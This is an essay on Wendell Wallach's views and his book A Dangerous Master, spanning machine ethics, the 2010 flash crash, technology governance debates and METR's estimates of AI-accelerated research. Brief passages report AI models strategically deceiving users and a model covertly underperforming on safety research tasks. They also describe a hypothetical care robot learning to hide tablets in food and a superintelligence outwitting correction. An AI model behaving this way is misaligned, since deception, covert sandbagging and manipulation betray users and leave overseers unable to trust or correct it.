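# Wendell Wallach's Singularity.FM interview on A Dangerous Master

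## What is the interview, and who are the two speakers?

Nikola Danaylov, host of the podcast Singularity.FM (earlier Singularity 1 on 1), interviews Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. They discuss Wallach's 2015 book *A Dangerous Master: How to Keep Technology from Slipping Beyond Our Control*. The book is about whether societies can still steer the technologies they produce, from artificial intelligence (AI) to gene editing, and what kind of oversight would help.

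The date and length of the conversation, the order of its topics and the exchanges between the two men are undocumented, so Wallach's views have to come from his books, talks and other interviews. The 10 July 2026 index of posts on Singularity Weblog, Danaylov's site, goes back to the podcast's first interview in 2010 and has no entry for Wallach. Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast* page has none among episodes 134 to 183, which date from around the time the book came out, and the site has none among the next fifty. A video that Danaylov released without a post would not appear in either place.

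### Danaylov and his show

The singularity in the show's name is, by one definition, a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and change comes too fast for anyone to foresee. Danaylov's site has a page with seventeen definitions.

He has run the podcast since 2010, often under the name Socrates. Play Podcasts' *Singularity.FM* lists 332 episodes and roughly 340 hours of audio as of May 2026. Most episodes ran between 46 and 87 minutes. The guests disagree with one another a good deal. They include Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did much to popularise the singularity, and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who called it science fiction. Wallach's question had also come up there before his book existed. The futurist James Martin gave an interview under the heading "We Can Control Accelerating Technology", while another post on the site quoted the novelist William Gibson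 for nearly the opposite view, that technologies drive social change and ideologies are attempts to steer.

Danaylov started out as an enthusiast, and around 2009 he wrote the first version of a manifesto for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In 2011 he attended Singularity University, a Californian programme on fast-moving technologies, on a full scholarship. He later attacked the programme in episode 183 of his show, titled "The Emperor Has No Clothes", complaining that it was neither about the singularity nor a university.

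Danaylov's settled view is that technology is not enough. His site's motto is "Technology is the How, not the Why or What", and he reasons that an excellent tool used for a bad purpose does more harm than good. In an episode titled "Technology is NOT Enough!", he compared the belief that science and technology will save the world to the belief that Jesus will. This bothered him because people who expect to be rescued have little reason to act. In *Get Your Why before AI*, Danaylov (2024) extended the comparison, describing Silicon Valley as the new Promised Land and entrepreneurs as its prophets.

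He applies this to his own purchases too. In March 2026 he told listeners that he had cancelled his paid ChatGPT subscription and switched to Anthropic's Claude because of the companies' values, not the quality of the technology.

### Wallach's career

Wallach came to the ethics of technology from an unusual background. He was a spiritual guru in the 1960s, according to *Wendell Wallach Interview* (2012), a podcast profile on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site. He later founded and ran two computer consulting companies, Farpoint Solutions and Omnia Consulting, according to *Wendell Wallach*, his official Carnegie Council biography.

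Wallach made his name in machine ethics, the study of how to build machines whose own choices take moral considerations into account. The field covers what a robot nurse should do when a patient refuses medicine and no one else is in the room, but not whether a hospital should buy the robot, which is an ordinary ethical question for its managers. Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, which Oxford University Press published in 2009. The book surveyed a field so new that it had no agreed name. Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021) gives "computational ethics" as the alternative to "machine ethics". More than a decade after the book, he and Allen returned to its subject in Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines with Colin Allen*.

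Wallach chaired the Yale bioethics center's work on technology and ethics for eleven years, according to Podpage's *Wendell Wallach*. He also belonged to the center's research groups on animal ethics, end-of-life care, neuroethics and post-traumatic stress. After *A Dangerous Master*, he edited an eight-volume library of essays on the ethics of emerging technologies, co-chaired a World Economic Forum council on technology, values and policy from 2016 to 2018, and was lead organiser of the first International Congress for the Governance of AI, according to the biography accompanying Machine Ethics Podcast's *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach*.

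From 2020 to 2024, Wallach was a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, where he and Anja Kaspersen founded and directed the Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative. The initiative's central question was whether people can use AI to make societies more equal, or whether AI will deepen existing inequalities and add new ones. Wallach's preliminary answer, which he gave Kaspersen in the 2021 interview, was that the digital economy and AI were contributing fundamentally to structural inequality and that nothing was correcting it.

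### The book

*A Dangerous Master* covers emerging technologies, which are still taking shape and have uncertain effects on society. The usual examples are AI, gene editing and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). The subject is much wider than that of *Moral Machines*, which is about how a designer should make a robot behave. Because nobody designs the combined effect of many industries, a book about that effect has to be largely about institutions.

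Wallach put his case briefly in a talk in Canada on 10 February 2016. According to the abstract in University of Waterloo's *A dangerous master* (2016), most people see technology as a source of promise and productivity, but many are uneasy about particular technologies and about technology's general course. Wallach thought they had reason to be uneasy, because societies were relying more and more on complex systems whose behaviour is hard to predict or fully control, and innovation was speeding up while oversight lagged behind.

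The opening chapters set up this problem. In *Wendell Wallach. A Dangerous Master*, teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame, Howard (2021) lists the main themes of chapters 1 and 2 as the "techstorm" and its opacity, then the "technosocial space". Techstorm is Wallach's word for the rapid, continuous arrival of new discoveries and tools. Technosocial space refers to technology and society as a single setting, in which neither makes sense without the other. Howard also told his students to notice how much the landscape had changed in just six years, a caution that applies to anyone reading the book now. The later chapters discuss remedies, including better coordination among the bodies that oversee a technology.

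Judging by Danaylov's motto and Wallach's book, the two men agree that more technology will not by itself produce a better society, but they may disagree about why. Danaylov's motto puts the fault in people's purposes, while Wallach's case would hold even if everyone's purposes were good, since a complex system can go wrong without anyone intending harm and a regulator can act too late. Danaylov has since moved some way toward this view. In a 2026 post, "The Why Is a Discipline", he conceded that a good purpose is not enough either, and he drew on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. His example was AI systems that work exactly as their designers intended and still produce bad outcomes.

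A second difference is about the field itself. Danaylov has written that there is no such thing as "tech ethics", only ethics, while Wallach ran a programme with both technology and ethics in its name for eleven years. Their views may be closer than this suggests, because someone can believe that moral principles are the same everywhere and still think that somebody needs to study gene editing closely enough to apply them to it.

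Sentient Publications reissued the book in paperback in 2024. Wallach wrote a new preface on recent breakthroughs in AI and other emerging technologies and the ethical issues they raise; the version in Carnegie Council's *Explore & Engage* listing is dated 18 April 2024. He then gave several interviews. In Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (3 June 2024), he and Samantha Hubner discussed the book's continued relevance, the prospects for international governance of AI, and why the public needs to understand these issues. UN Library & Archives Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism* series interviewed him for an episode titled "A Dangerous Master Revisited", and London Futurists' *The double-edged sword of technology, with Wendell Wallach* used the book's subtitle as its opening question. An earlier conversation on the Future of Life Institute's AI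 Alignment Podcast moves from machine ethics to governance, as his career did.

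## Can a machine be taught right from wrong?

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen answered with a qualified yes. They thought engineers could give machines some ability to take moral considerations into account, and would soon have to, because computers were already acting in situations their programmers had not foreseen. They left open whether a machine could ever be a moral agent the way a person is. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes the more modest aim of getting machines to act as if they were moral agents.

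Their reason extended ordinary concerns about product safety. An autonomous system that unknowingly causes harm may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but people still need protection from it. Hundreds of engineers may work on separate parts of a complicated machine, and none of them can predict how the whole will respond to something new. The machine itself therefore has to recognise that an action could do harm and choose another.

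### Two scales

The theory rates every tool on its autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person directing it, and on its sensitivity to moral considerations. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Wallach gave a hammer as an example of a tool with neither. A thermostat has very little of each, since it registers the temperature and switches the heating on or off. A tool can also have much more of one than the other. An aircraft's autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and hardly any moral sensitivity. A program that advises doctors on informed consent is sensitive to moral considerations, but the doctor makes every decision.

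Some philosophers disliked this use of "autonomy", which in the Kantian tradition means acting on reasons one has reflected on. Allen defended it in the 2022 conversation that Carnegie Council published, saying that a machine can act in the world without anyone checking each decision, even if it doesn't reflect on its reasons.

As machines move up the scales, they pass through three stages. The first is operational morality, in which designers anticipate nearly every situation the machine will meet and fix its moral behaviour in advance. When designers can no longer do this, the machine needs functional morality, which is some ability to detect and weigh moral considerations itself. The last stage is full moral agency, in which a machine would be responsible for its choices as an adult is. Philosophers and lawyers often think this requires sentience and free will. Wallach and Allen concentrated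 on functional morality.

Whether a machine is in the first or second stage depends as much on its surroundings as on the machine itself. A delivery robot might have all the responses it needs for a locked warehouse but far too few for a hospital corridor. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) therefore considered it part of the task to keep machines in settings where they behave reliably.

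### Rules, learning or both

In the top-down approach, a designer chooses an ethical theory or a list of rules and programs the machine to follow it. One candidate is utilitarianism, in which the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. Another is the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey humans unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the other two.

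Rules are attractive because people can read them and argue about them, but applying them is harder. Asimov wrote many stories about cases where his laws conflict or two people give a robot contradictory orders. A single principle such as utilitarianism avoids conflicts between rules, but the machine must then work out the consequences of each action, which have no natural end. This requires a great deal of knowledge about the world and human psychology.

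A machine may also reach answers that people reject. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach illustrated this with the philosophers' runaway train. Most people would switch the train to a track where it kills one worker instead of five. Few would push a large man off a bridge to stop it, although that would also kill one person to save five.

In the bottom-up approach, a machine learns without written rules, somewhat as a child does. It tries out actions or studies examples, receives rewards for good behaviour, and picks up a pattern. Wallach and Allen also included simulated evolution, in which programs compete and the better ones reproduce. Deciding what to reward is difficult, because someone has to recognise good behaviour before a machine can learn it. Even children, the obvious model for this approach, do not reliably grow up to be good people.

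A learned judgement can also be hard to explain. Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor trained a simple neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to classify the actions described in statements such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" as acceptable or unacceptable. The results were mixed. According to Wallach, the network would probably also have needed explicit principles to be accurate and to explain its judgements.

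That is the case for a hybrid, which Wallach and Allen favoured. Learning supplies quick responses, and explicit principles provide a way to check them. But parts that work by different methods have to exchange information, and the designer has to decide which part prevails when they disagree. Wallach recalled on the Machine Ethics Podcast that he and Allen sketched such a design late in the book. They had developed it with the computer scientist Stan Franklin from a theory of consciousness in which pieces of information compete for attention and the winner is broadcast to the whole mind.

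### A patient refuses her tablets

In an example that is not from the book, a robot looks after an elderly woman at home, and one evening she refuses her heart tablets. If the designers foresaw a refusal and programmed the robot to record it and call a nurse, operational morality is enough. But suppose the nurse does not answer, and the woman says the tablets made her fall yesterday.

A top-down robot might work from the four duties that Wallach listed for medical ethics: respect, autonomy, beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). Autonomy, here the patient's right to decide, is a reason to accept her refusal. Beneficence is a reason to persuade her. Non-maleficence supports both choices, since a missed dose and another fall are both dangerous. The list doesn't rank the duties, and ranking them creates another problem. If avoiding harm comes first, as it did for Asimov,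 the robot has grounds to force the tablet on her.

A bottom-up robot can learn bad behaviour without malfunctioning. If its designers reward it for every dose she swallows, it may learn to remind her kindly, but it may equally learn to nag her, or to hide the tablet in her soup if that works better. If they reward it for her contentment instead, it may learn to stop mentioning tablets.

A hybrid robot would have a few fixed rules, such as never using force, never deceiving, and calling the emergency services once a missed dose becomes dangerous. Within those rules, it would learn how to talk to this particular woman. This looks like the best of the three approaches, but the rules help only if the robot interprets the situation correctly. "Respect an informed refusal" is a good rule, but a robot can't apply it without being able to distinguish a decision from confusion or from fright after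 a fall.

Reasoning alone is not enough here, so Wallach and Allen thought a machine would also need what Wallach called "supra-rational faculties": emotions, social skill, consciousness, and having a body in a particular place. He argued that people rely on emotional and social knowledge to notice what a problem is about in the first place. They also often work out what is appropriate as they respond to one another, so a machine that had finished its moral calculation beforehand would miss something. He did not think feelings should overrule reason, and he granted that a machine without prejudice or fear might consider more options than people do and sometimes choose better.

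How much emotional intelligence a machine needs depends on its job. Wallach thought a financial system could calculate net welfare without any, while a service robot in health care or in the home would have to read people's emotions.

Whether a machine needs to have emotions or only to read them remains unsettled. The robot could detect fear in the woman's voice and respond well while feeling nothing. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, a leading figure in German machine ethics, considers empathy one of the roots of morality and people's empathy with robots an illusion, according to Perfil's *Catrin Misselhorn* (2026). She still thinks it can be acceptable for machines to make moral decisions in some areas but not others. Wallach and Allen could agree, since the care robot has to be good enough at one job and can pass doubtful cases to a person.

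### Yampolskiy's objection

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, thinks trying to teach machines ethics is a mistake. He was a guest on Danaylov's show in September 2015, and *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Superintelligence* (Danaylov, 2015) lists "why machine ethics and robot rights are misguided" among its topics.

Yampolskiy had already argued in an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), that there is no agreed standard to put into a machine because people have never agreed on ethics, and that nobody needs a machine that debates right and wrong. He wanted machines that are safe and obey the law, and he challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves.

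Wallach and Allen have a good reply in the case of the care robot. Making the robot safe requires someone to decide whether forcing a person to take a tablet or letting them miss it is the greater harm, and that is an ethical decision. They also did not offer moral reasoning as a substitute for control. In 2007 Wallach called for values and controls that a system could not easily override, and for limits on machines' ability to make other machines. If machines proved unmanageable, he wanted more human intervention in their decisions, and he was prepared to see some research abandoned.

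The reply is weaker against a machine much more intelligent than its makers, which is Yampolskiy's main worry. If its moral judgement were slightly wrong, people might have no way to correct it, and his demand for proof starts to look reasonable. Allen (2011) doubted the premise in *The Future of Moral Machines*, though his doubts were more reassuring then than they are now. He was sceptical about the singularity and thought that "friendly AI", meaning very intelligent machines that are reliably good to people, would require considerable scientific progress.

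### What the authors made of later progress

For more than a decade both men saw little progress. In 2019 Wallach compared machine ethics with value alignment, the attempt to match an AI system's goals to human values. He said researchers in value alignment had tended to start from a hugely intelligent machine and ask how to control it, whereas he and Allen had started from simple machines and worked up. He thought both groups were doing things in the wrong order, and he was still waiting for a breakthrough. In 2024 he told the Machine Ethics Podcast that researchers had done very little, though a few hybrid experiments were taking shape.

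Most of their attention went to Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI (no connection with Colin Allen) that gave a moral verdict on any action a user typed in. Its makers trained it partly on people's judgements of such actions. They rejected the top-down route because they thought philosophers had been trying it for centuries without success.

Allen was scathing about the result in the Carnegie Council conversation. Users found that Delphi rated mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, and genocide as acceptable if it saved a certain number of people. Allen got it to rate putting such a system on the internet as unacceptable. The team added disclaimers within a couple of weeks. Allen thought the team had never considered the hybrid approach he had been recommending since 2000.

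The criticism that the two men took most seriously came from Deborah Johnson, who asked why they focused on autonomous machines at all. In practice people and machines work together, and people often set the machines' roles. Both men then focused more on that collaboration. Allen noticed that people do most of the adapting. A friend of his played with a Google program that guesses what users have drawn. It showed her drawings that it recognised, and she began to draw like them. She was sure that the program was getting better as she played, but it was not learning.

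Wallach and Allen also acknowledged a disagreement that the book had played down. Allen thinks fully moral machines are possible in principle, while Wallach doubts that engineers can ever implement some of the higher capacities that moral judgement draws on.

### Language models

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The chatbots built on them can discuss almost any moral question and give reasons, which Guarini's network could not. Nobody could list in advance every situation they will face, so operational morality cannot be enough. Their developers have ended up with something like the hybrid approach.

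OpenAI's version is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI. The company dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

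The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude has a similar structure. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make biological weapons. For everything else, Anthropic prefers good judgement to strict rules. It explains its reasons at length in the document, which it also uses to train Claude.

The care robot's ban on force, though, was a fixed limit that its learned part could not cross, whereas a rule in a constitution is largely something for the model to learn from. Training makes the model likely to follow the rule, but only as a learned habit. So even the top-down part is learned from the bottom up, with the usual uncertainty about what the machine has really learned. Sarah Hubbard, co-author of a study of how models respond to moral dilemmas, told Harvard's Ash Center that models have sacrificed truth to please their users and have even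 strategically deceived them.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) give a subtler example in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They put 22 dilemmas to several models and a representative US sample of 285 people. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models were more inclined than the people to do nothing.

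A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice flipped when the researchers reworded the question to make "no" mean the opposite course of action. People did not show this bias. The researchers compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the bias.

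Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, and the effect may be smaller today. Still, it is hard to say the studied models were weighing moral considerations, since rewording a question doesn't change those considerations.

Machines look better when people are asked to judge them. Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had proposed a moral Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In one version, which Allen and colleagues described in 2006, a judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. The test's inventors worried that this standard was too low, because people often behave badly.

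In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues tried a variant with 299 American adults that compared written moral evaluations instead of actions, which the 2006 version had compared. OpenAI's GPT-4 failed because the participants could tell which evaluations it had written. But they had also rated its evaluations above the human ones on almost every dimension, and that perceived quality may be why they could identify them.

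OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. This counts in Yampolskiy's favour, because something like moral sensitivity accompanied behaviour that made the machine harder to trust.

Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, has worked on how to test AI systems for moral competence. He does not believe current systems have it, but he told the university that future ones might.

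In his most direct recent statement, *Chatbot Constipation Syndrome*, Wallach (2026) disagreed with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had contended in May 2026 that a version of Claude was conscious. In Wallach's view, a chatbot feels nothing even when it writes that it is happy to see someone. He considers it neither sentient nor conscious, and thinks it may lack some kinds of discrimination and understanding. He is nearly as critical of people who are certain that chatbots only mimic, and he wants a new category for AI, which he regards as neither biological nor inanimate.

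Wallach doesn't say there whether chatbots are moral, but his earlier work suggests that if refined moral judgement depends on feeling and understanding, a chatbot can sound moral without being a moral agent. It could still have functional morality, which doesn't require feelings. The danger is that people will mistake it for a moral agent. In 2024, Wallach said he worried less about superintelligence than about systems that people believe are more intelligent than they are, because people will put those systems in charge of critical decisions.

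## Why did Wallach think technology was slipping beyond control?

In *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach expected crises to become more frequent because systems were unpredictable and oversight lagged behind. Around the time the book came out in 2015, the Connecticut public radio station WNPR reported his prediction that crises in public health and the economy would increase dramatically over the next 20 years.

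Complex systems are hard to predict because their parts interact in far more combinations than engineers can test. The speed of innovation makes this worse. Wallach wrote about the "pacing problem", the gap between a technology's arrival and the laws and oversight that would make it safe. He granted that the gap had always existed but thought the techstorm was widening it. In *Surviving the Techstorm*, her review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, Eleonore Pauwels noted that he also emphasized the role of military research and of promoters who advertise the immediate benefits and play down the risks.

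Dependence on technology also speeds up its adoption. A hospital that moves its records onto computers soon needs software to protect them, and then more software to manage that software. Each purchase creates demand for the next and makes it harder to go back.

An increase in risky systems does not guarantee more crises. If the number of systems doubles but engineers and regulators learn to make each one half as likely to fail badly, the expected number of crises stays the same. Wallach therefore also had to assume that people learn too slowly to keep up, which his critics dispute.

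### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and published a joint report that September.

Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and the main share indices were down more than 4%. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began using a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly it had to sell.

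Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They also began trading contracts rapidly back and forth with one another, which produced a lot of volume but very little net buying.

The selling program based its pace on trading volume, which rose even when traders were only passing the same contracts around. Suppose 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, and the program therefore offered 4,500 for sale in the next. If traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts around, the program would offer 9,000, although no new buyer had appeared. The regulators concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb more selling.

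Buyers' standing offers for E-Minis fell to 1% of their level that morning, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010). The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy them used automated systems designed to pause when prices moved too far. These systems paused, leaving sellers with even fewer buyers. The indices dropped a further 5 to 6% in minutes. Regulators counted over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, according to TraderPlanet. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion.

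This is good evidence for Wallach's claim about complexity. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit". The selling program followed its instructions and the pauses worked, but together they produced a result nobody had intended.

The crash also shows that people can sometimes control a system they cannot predict. An automatic five-second halt in E-Mini trading stopped the fall without its designers having to foresee this particular crash, and prices soon began to recover.

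The evidence on whether regulators kept pace with technology is mixed. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, computers traded in microseconds, while regulators took almost five months after the crash to publish their findings, and their advisory committee made its recommendations only in February 2011. But within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares.

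A single crash cannot show that crises are becoming more frequent. Markets swung violently again on the morning of 24 August 2015, when, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, E-Minis fell to a 5% limit and trading paused for five minutes. Two episodes in five years are still too few to show a trend, and markets had better safeguards by the second one.

### Inflection points and Collingridge's dilemma

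Wallach thought people could still regain control if they acted at an inflection point, a period when they can change a technology's course with reasonable effort. Pauwels's example was CRISPR, a tool for editing genes at chosen places. In 2016 scientists were already using it widely in research, but societies could still decide whether to allow edits that children would inherit. Afterwards, companies, customers and laws adapt to the technology, and changing course becomes very difficult.

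David Collingridge had described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences well enough to know what to regulate. By the time the harm is clear, the economy often depends on the technology so much that it is very hard to control. Builders could have avoided asbestos cheaply at the start, for example, but few people understood the danger until it was in a great many buildings.

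An inflection point is useful only if people learn enough about a technology before it becomes too hard to change, which is not guaranteed. They can improve their chances by studying the technology earlier or by designing it so that it stays easy to change. Wallach focused mostly on acting early, which he called "upstream governance", but he admitted that it is hard to tell sensible precaution from overreaction. A trading halt is an example of the second approach, because it is easy to impose even when computers already dominate the market.

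Publishers Weekly accepted Wallach's argument that people too often ask whether they can build something and too rarely ask whether they should. He did not claim that asking would always have helped, since nobody understood the dangers of asbestos or X-rays at first. His stronger examples were technologies whose dangers were obvious but whose promoters assumed the benefits outweighed them.

### What counts as losing control

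In a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, Wallach said that to be in control, people should understand what a system does and be able to restrain it, whether it trades shares or selects military targets. If they could not, he considered the system unacceptable and wanted brakes that would keep its owners accountable.

People can lose this kind of control gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up. A bank might let a program trade unsupervised because its rivals do, then dismiss the staff who knew how to trade without it. The managers can still switch the program off, but only by losing much of their business. This can happen even if the program isn't intelligent and has no goals of its own. In his 2016 talk at the University of Waterloo, Wallach called unemployment caused by technology the more immediate concern, because it threatens people's control over their own lives. He also found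 it hard to tell whether people were surrendering their future to technology and economic pressure or only appeared to be.

A takeover by a superintelligent machine would be quite different from a gradual loss of control, because the machine would have its own goals and could outwit the people trying to correct it. When people lose control gradually, they usually have time to change course, though this gets harder the longer they wait. A takeover might leave no time, so the safeguards would have to work before anyone switched the machine on.

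Over the years, Wallach continued to see this second danger as real but distant, and he put other harms first. In 2016 he called the singularity a "symbolic, yet speculative" picture of total loss of control. In 2021 he thought machines that rival people in nearly every activity were a long way off, but he also spoke of a "looming threat" of machines smarter than humans, and remarked that even a hundred years did not seem long to someone in his seventies. In the preface to the 2024 edition, signed in November 2023, he wrote that generative AI had reawakened "speculative nightmares" about superintelligence.

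He was doubtful partly because he did not think intelligence was a single thing that a machine could have more of. In 2021 he listed abilities that AI lacked, including common sense, emotional intelligence and an understanding of what words mean, and expected people to keep some of these advantages for decades. But a machine that lacks some human abilities could still be dangerous, because if it is good enough at software, planning and persuasion, it could get beyond its makers' control.

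Pauwels agreed with Wallach about public debate and the pace of innovation, but mainly criticized how he discussed the more distant future. She found a "whiff of science fiction" in his prose about designer babies and copies of people's minds, and suspected it contained more fiction than science. She also called his view of the debate over transhumanism "unduly Manichean", meaning too neatly divided into good and evil. She worried more that talk of perfecting human biology would distract people from the social causes of ill health, such as poverty and poor access to care. Her criticism leaves his main argument largely intact, since that argument doesn't depend on those scenarios and also applies to simpler failures such as the flash crash, which involved a badly designed selling program.

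### The case for permissionless innovation

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, thinks technological progress is much too slow. In Reason's *Riding the Techstorm*, he objected that history contradicts Wallach's prediction. Electricity, cars, vaccines, pesticides and computers all brought risks, but people in modern societies live much longer and healthier lives than their ancestors. He attributes this to inventors' freedom to take those risks.

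Bailey also disputed Wallach's examples. Wallach had warned that the long-term effects of genetically modified crops on people were unknown, though he conceded there was little evidence of extra risk. Bailey replied that every independent scientific organisation that had evaluated the current crops had found them safe to eat. Wallach had also cited a German study that found twice the usual rate of leukaemia among young children living near nuclear plants. Bailey pointed to a later French study that found no such link.

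Bailey's best example is the ozone layer. Nobody foresaw that propellants in spray cans would damage it, so no committee would have blocked them in advance. (Bailey calls the chemicals hydrofluorocarbons, but they were chlorofluorocarbons.) Governments banned them by treaty after scientists discovered the harm, and Bailey takes this as proof that progress works by trial and error. But governments around the world made that correction, which fits poorly with his conclusion that the governance of innovation is the real "dangerous master".

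Adam Thierer, who writes on technology policy, made a more moderate case in Technology Liberation Front's *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016). He supports "permissionless innovation", which means letting people try new technologies by default and dealing with problems as they appear. He thinks planners cannot know in advance which innovations to slow down, and that society does not agree on the values they would use to choose. Delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment.

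Thierer called the book by far the most thoughtful work of technological criticism he had read in recent years, but he thought Wallach had little evidence that the pace of change was making people's lives worse. He also complained that Wallach never gave a clear test for when precaution is justified. Under Thierer's own rough test, precaution is justified only for harms that are highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

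Wallach had conceded a substantial part of Bailey's argument in the book. He wrote that precaution can delay useful research and that countries with strict rules may lose out to competitors. In the 2024 preface he admitted that clean energy had become cheaper much faster than he had predicted, and that there was no clear evidence that releasing a genetically modified organism had caused a major crisis. He also credited mRNA vaccines with preventing countless deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic.

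Wallach's best answer comes from the Industrial Revolution, which eventually made people richer but first brought child labour, dangerous factories and misery for much of the workforce. Their great-grandchildren's prosperity was little comfort to those workers. In 2021 he also complained that whenever legislators try to restrain a technology, people tell them they do not understand it and will undermine innovation. This is a fair complaint about how people use the argument, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

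Life expectancy cannot settle the dispute. Suppose a technology saves a million lives a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing 200 million people. On average it kills twice as many people as it saves, yet it has about a 60% chance of going fifty years without the disaster. For most of that time, Bailey's evidence would look excellent. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. A 1% annual risk would also fail Thierer's requirement that harm be highly probable.

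Better evidence would be a count of serious crises since 2015 in which a technology was a main cause, along with how bad each one was and how long people took to correct it. The count would support Wallach if crises became more frequent or corrections slower, and Bailey if crises became rarer and corrections faster as the technologies spread. Counting would be difficult because Wallach gave no baseline and did not define a crisis. COVID-19, for example, was a public health crisis, but people still dispute whether it came from a laboratory, and technology did a great deal to end it.

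### METR and the pace of AI research

Wallach's claim about pace is easier to test, at least for AI. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times.

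The public part of the estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it.

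In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculated what such a speed-up would require. Progress comes from more computing power and from better ideas about how to use it. If each had contributed half of past progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, better ideas would have to come three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

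Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of new ideas grows with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's rough estimate was ten times, because ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve. She stressed that the number was very uncertain. If it is even roughly right, Anthropic would find it very hard to go back to working without AI, which is the kind of dependence Wallach described.

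The assessment supports Wallach's claim that innovation is speeding up, but only at one company and mostly on tasks with clear answers. It does not cover gene editing or nanotechnology. It also makes his belief that superintelligence is distant look less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Still, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

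Wallach's argument also requires oversight to lag behind, and there is some evidence that it does. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered Anthropic's models of 15 July, almost four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

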